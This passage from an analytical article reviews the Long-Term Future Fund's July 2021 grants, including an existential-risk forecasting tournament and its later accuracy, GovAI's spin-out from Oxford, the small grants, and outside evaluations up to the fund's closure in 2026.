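Another problem is that the probabilities are very small. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the answers were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters but couldn't say how much smaller. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

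Reciprocal scoring seemed to support the lower estimates, since people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to see less risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put AI extinction risk at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. However, Hadshar and the institute found that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may have reflected familiarity more than judgement.

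### Debate and accuracy

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament had done very little to persuade either side. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled working with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well.

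A smaller project in 2023 gave participants a better chance to change each other's minds through debate. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and the gap hardly narrowed. Learning the answer to even the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was expected to close it by only about one percentage point. Karger concluded that poor engagement wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Both groups expected very powerful AI by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the worried group put the risk of a terrible outcome over the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

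By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published its analysis in September and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
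|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On these questions, the payment scheme in the original proposal would have rewarded teams for talking experts out of the better forecasts.

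The climate questions are a reason for caution about assuming that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are also better. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

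Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a simple forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend forecast.

For Bergal's purpose, the most important result was that accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The organisers had hoped that early answers would help show whose long-run forecasts deserved trust, but so far they don't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. All these forecasts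 date from October 2022 or earlier, so they don't reflect anything participants have learned from AI's progress since.

### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI had been a research centre at the University of Oxford. Its head, Allan Dafoe, took a senior job at the AI company DeepMind and could no longer run a university centre. GovAI therefore became a nonprofit under Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel also led a new group for the governance researchers who stayed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

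The LTFF and another funder shared the $257,000 budget, which was for three months of Markus Anderljung's time setting up the organisation, the salaries of its first two employees, and legal and other costs. The new nonprofit planned to build a community of researchers and practitioners, organise conferences, award scholarships and prizes, and perhaps make grants.

Bergal had found several of GovAI's reports informative, including one on the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. Another covered lessons from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But she guessed that most of GovAI's impact had come from training people who went on to do good work there and elsewhere. She also suspected that its academic ties had attracted talented people who wouldn't have joined an ordinary nonprofit.

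The main risk was therefore the loss of Oxford's prestige. If Bergal was right about where GovAI's impact came from, a decline in recruitment would hurt it more than publishing a few fewer reports. She hoped that GovAI's reputation and its remaining connections at FHI would make up for the loss. Those connections ended when FHI closed in April 2024. GovAI survived the closure, and its independence now looks more valuable than it did in 2021, when Bergal discussed it mostly as a disadvantage.

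GovAI might have found its start-up money without the LTFF. In the second half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a recommended grant to GovAI of $591,000 from Jaan Tallinn, more than three times what the LTFF had paid. But GovAI needed staff and legal work early on, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was to receive Tallinn's money on its behalf, which suggests that the new organisation wasn't yet handling large donations itself.

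### The small grants

The remaining seven grants total $69,024, about 7% of the round. In several cases the managers cared more about the person than the project. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economics doctoral student at Stanford, received $11,440 to hire assistants to collect data on close American referendums. Close votes are useful because places where a measure narrowly passed probably resemble places where it narrowly failed, so later differences in the law are more likely to come from the vote itself. Campaigners could use the results to estimate how long a victory lasts. Bergal was more interested in Freitas-Groff's career, because references had called Freitas-Groff one of the movement's most promising economists.

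Rodriguez reasoned similarly about the $3,600 grant to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). The grant funded Adin Richards, an undergraduate at Brown University, to study how farming could continue after a nuclear war. Rodriguez doubted that the project would settle how likely civilisation was to recover, or that it would reach the policymakers ALLFED had in mind. But Richards had impressed her when they spoke, and his references were good. The grant was small compared with the $979,000 that Tallinn gave ALLFED later that year, in the same round of recommendations that included GovAI.

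Fabio Haenel received $1,571 to attend a science diplomacy summer school in Barcelona. Haenel wanted to move into policy on emerging technologies, and Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, had met Haenel and formed a good impression. Bergal left it to Haenel to judge whether the course was useful. A longer investigation could easily have cost more than the grant.

Effective Altruism Switzerland received $11,094 for four more students in a new summer research programme. Other programmes had referred the students after running out of places, and FHI had cancelled its own programme that year. Bergal wasn't sure how good the Swiss programme was. She supported the grant partly because the programme might otherwise have accepted the four without a stipend, which she thought would be unhealthy for the whole group.

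Thomas Moynihan received $27,819 for six months' work on a book about why longtermism had become popular now rather than earlier in history. Bergal thought books could bring such ideas into the mainstream. The grant covered Moynihan's salary until money from another funder arrived. Brad Saad, a philosopher at Rutgers University, received $3,500 to study the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. If we do, there is an existential risk that whoever runs it will switch it off. Gleave called the hypothesis highly speculative but credible enough to justify organising the literature and suggesting further research.

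Hubinger's case for the $10,000 grant to Dan Hendrycks was the weakest of all. Hendrycks planned a competition to build a better hedonometer, a tool that tracks how happy a population is. Existing hedonometers relied on things like the mood of Twitter posts. Hubinger agreed that these were poor measures but called his own case "pretty weak", because he didn't fully understand what a better one would be for. Besides the possible benefit to alignment, he could suggest only that better measures might someday inform public policy.

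Hubinger approved the competition grant because Hendrycks had a good track record and little could go wrong. Hubinger saw entrants' time as the main downside, and he hoped people would enter only if they thought it worthwhile. Hendrycks didn't take the money, and the fund had little reason to find someone else to run the competition because Hubinger had relied almost entirely on Hendrycks's judgement.

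## How the grants and the fund were later judged

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the July 2021 grants as a set. Readers left a few comments on the report, and Bergal later praised one of the grants. The other judgements concern different rounds or the fund as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about these 18 decisions.

### Comments on the report

The comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post were friendly. One reader was glad to see so much good work getting support and thanked the managers for explaining their uncertainties. Another, who had been searching for every name on Google and choosing the first result, asked for clear start and end dates and a link to each grantee's website or LinkedIn profile.

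The reader who asked for links pointed out that many of the grants depended on the specific person, and the managers did often have firmer views about an applicant than about the project. A donor who wanted to question Hubinger's confidence in Hepburn, for example, would have needed to know what Hepburn had done.

No commenter disputed any of the grants. Some of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants had drawn scathing criticism, but its absence here is only weak evidence that readers approved. The decisions were at least five months old by January 2022, so critics may have seen little point in arguing.

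### Bergal looks back

In August 2023, when she stepped down as chair, Bergal listed seven public grantees that stood out among the fund's "great" grants. The forecasting tournament was the only one from the July 2021 report. The list also included Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and David Krueger, Krasheninnikov's adviser.

Bergal didn't explain her choices, and she had written up the tournament grant herself. She praised the tournament only weeks after the organisers released their results, and two years before they analysed how the early forecasts had turned out, so her praise can't reflect the forecasts' accuracy. She left out the round's alignment researchers, but that means little because she was only naming favourites.

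Bergal considered rolling applications her biggest change as chair and guessed that they had considerably increased the fund's impact. They brought in projects that other funders would have missed because of fixed deadlines or narrower interests. But they also made work harder for the part-time managers, who could previously plan around three busy periods a year and now had to track a separate deadline for each application.

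Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, almost eight times as many as in 2020, worth about $9.1 million in total. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the movement, left less money available elsewhere, which brought in more applicants and made each decision harder.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response took 29 days, longer than the 21 days EA Funds had aimed for in most cases. The average response time across the fund's whole history was 54 days, though Bergal warned that this figure was very unstable. Bergal apologised to the applicants affected and accepted a fair share of the blame.

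By 2023, the managers also talked to each other less. Usually only one investigated an application, and Bergal gave it a second look. She described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Six managers had discussed and scored proposals for the May 2021 report, so later complaints about the fund's process may not apply equally to the July grants.

Bergal also defended letting grantees opt out of public reports and replacing detailed payout reports with a database. She thought both decisions gave the public less information but led to more good grants, and that this tradeoff was worth it for the LTFF.

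The argument is stronger for letting people opt out of public reporting. This attracted applicants who would otherwise have stayed away, and only 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to unreported grants. Dropping the detailed reports saved the managers time, but it also left nearly all the other grants without published reasoning. Bergal had hoped that individual managers would still publish their own reports, and admitted that they were never going to do so without her active encouragement.

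### Money within social circles

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager who hadn't co-written the July report, replied to Bergal the next day. Kagan said that managers had so little time that they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions. They could therefore easily fund people from effective altruism and the overlapping rationalist community, but were much more likely to overlook promising outsiders. Kagan added that this also favoured individuals over ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess. Kagan had left because of other duties after FTX collapsed, and stayed away partly because of doubts about a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

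The July report supports some of this. It openly mentions a personal acquaintance only once, in the $1,571 grant to Haenel, whom Vollmer had met. Links through earlier funding are more common. Collman had already received two LTFF grants, Bernardi joined a project the fund had paid for before, and the fund had supported Krasheninnikov's adviser. Alexandru had received money from Open Philanthropy, where Bergal worked. These four grants total $176,495, or 18% of the round.

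A less obvious link involves the $3,600 ALLFED grant. The application cited research by Luisa Rodriguez, the manager who recommended the grant, on whether the collapse of society would lead to extinction. Bergal and colleagues printed the passage without comment. This is the kind of connection Kagan was worried about, although the amount was small and Rodriguez's expertise made her an obvious person to assess the work.

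The largest grant is a partial counterexample, since the tournament's organisers came from outside the existential risk field. But Tetlock was already famous, so funding the tournament doesn't show that the managers could recognise talented strangers. The grants to Englander, Sandbrink and Saad are better evidence, since the managers mentioned no previous connection with any of them. The three received $108,450 in total, nearly all of it for Englander.

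None of this shows whether known applicants had an unfair advantage. Testing that would require comparing them with equally good applicants whom the managers didn't know and the fund rejected, but the managers published nothing about rejected applications for this period. The July report also has no recusal notes like the one for Hubinger in May, so either no conflicts of interest arose or nobody recorded them publicly.

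Kagan proposed hiring managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested training junior grantmakers to rate each application's potential for harm, so that senior managers would have to check only the riskier ones.

Bergal was sceptical because weaker evaluators she had worked with sometimes wanted to reject grants she thought were really good, or missed a serious drawback. She couldn't tell how far to trust their summaries, so she felt she had to read the full applications herself. Kagan, who hadn't done the hiring, conceded that Bergal might be right about how hard it was. Still, Bergal's checks could only catch mistakes she could recognise. If experts and their contacts tended to overlook the same people, having another expert read the application wouldn't help much.

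### What happened to earlier grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* is the closest thing to a grant-by-grant evaluation of the fund, and covers its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. It came out in June 2021, while the managers were still making the July grants. Sempere searched Google and two community forums for each grantee, then judged whether the grant had met expectations. He excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, which left 23.

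| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private because a harsh or mistaken one could hurt the grantee. One of the two he published was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 afterwards, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the videos' real value depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure.

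Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but they received only 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants with very little information raises the success rate to 65%. Sempere put the rate at 30% to 40%. He at first assumed that grantees with no visible results had failed, but follow-up showed that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

These rates can't simply be applied to July 2021. Of the five managers who wrote that round's report, only Habryka had been with the fund in 2018 and 2019. Only one grant in Sempere's sample paid for someone to learn new skills, while the July round also supported several people's degrees, whose benefits may take many years to appear. Success relative to expectations is also a poor basis for comparison when the expectations differ. Hubinger was excited about Hay's project but thought Englander's grant was marginal,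 so the same result could count as a disappointment for Hay's and a success for Englander's.

A success rate also leaves out how large the successes were. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little and a few big successes to justify the rest. On that view, a fund with many failures could still be a good use of money, and one with hardly any might be too cautious. The tournament received a fifth of the July money, so a verdict on the round depends much more on it than on most of the small grants.

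### Calls for public follow-up

Three years after Sempere's review, the fund still didn't regularly publish outcomes. In July 2022, it had granted $100,000 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. *Review of Past Grants* (2024) found no trace of the game almost two years later and called for a thorough evaluation of past grants.

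The manager who had assessed the game replied that the result made it a bad grant in retrospect, but that early-stage projects usually fail. The grant also came when money was abundant and good opportunities were hard to find. The manager told donors who wanted the rigour of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, not to give to the LTFF, because nobody could offer that kind of analysis for work on the long-term future.

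This is a fair answer to the demand for precise estimates of impact, but it doesn't explain why the fund couldn't report whether a game, a paper or a book existed. Grantees already sent progress reports every six months, according to another reply from the fund's staff. If this rule also applied in 2021, the fund should have had private information about many of the July grants.

One commenter thought it would be reasonable to spend 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on public follow-up, which for the July round would be about $20,000 to $79,000. Even the lower figure is more than any of the seven smallest July grants. A fund worker regretted the lack of public retrospectives and said that doing better ones would be a top priority if there were more time.

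### Giving What We Can's recommendation

The fund received a more favourable outside assessment from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and advises them where to give. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the LTFF. Giving What We Can's researchers found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, so they split the budget of a new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks equally between the two.

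They thought that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. They also knew of no clearly better option for donors in this area. But they wanted managers to record more, better and more varied reasoning, and to answer applicants faster. They thought both problems arose mainly because the fund struggled to keep up with the growing number of applications.

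The July write-ups contain more reasoning than most of the fund's later ones, but each gives essentially one manager's view, so the request for more variety applies to 2021 too. For example, a dissenting manager's objections to Englander's grant would have helped readers judge how marginal it was.

Giving What We Can spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Its researchers acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited access to information and a lack of direct expertise, and they compared only two funds in this area. Their recommendation was mainly a judgement about where donors should give in 2023, and is weak evidence about what the 2021 grants had achieved.

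Giving What We Can (2025) listed the LTFF among its next priorities for re-evaluation, but the fund closed before that happened. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the researchers approached eight candidates that year and found only one ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. Longview was also closing the fund that had been recommended alongside the LTFF in 2023.

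### The fund closes

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, gave several reasons for the closure in the fund's announcement, and noted that other managers might not share all of them. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

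Legal difficulties also played a part. Many of the grants that excited Parikh most were unusual, including grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. They took disproportionate time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Parikh found that this affected which grants he was willing to consider. Fourteen of the 18 July grants had gone to individuals, so the problem affected a kind of grant that had long been central to the fund.

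Parikh decided against handing the fund to a new team under its old name because he thought the track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team should earn its own reputation. By the same reasoning, the July grants are limited evidence about the fund in its last years. Bergal, Hubinger, Gleave and Rodriguez had all stopped managing it well before 2026, which left only Habryka from the team that wrote the July report.

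The outgoing managers kept control of up to three quarters of the remaining money, about $2.8 million, and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter supported this but said the more important conflict was bias in who received the money, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues. Kagan had raised much the same concern three years earlier.

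The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. On its page about the fund, Giving What We Can treats this as a positive signal, because the managers could have granted the money themselves. But its researchers won't extend their 2023 recommendation to the new fund and plan to evaluate it in early 2027.

EA Funds gave the successor a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and began hiring a full-time associate. This is closer to what Kagan had wanted than to Parikh's view that people with other main jobs often make better grantmakers.

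EA Funds also promised quarterly public reports on the new fund, the first before the end of 2026. They are to include response times, an assessment of impact and explanations of a representative selection of grants. Donors would learn more about results than they did from the July 2021 report, but they would no longer get a paragraph of reasoning for every grant.
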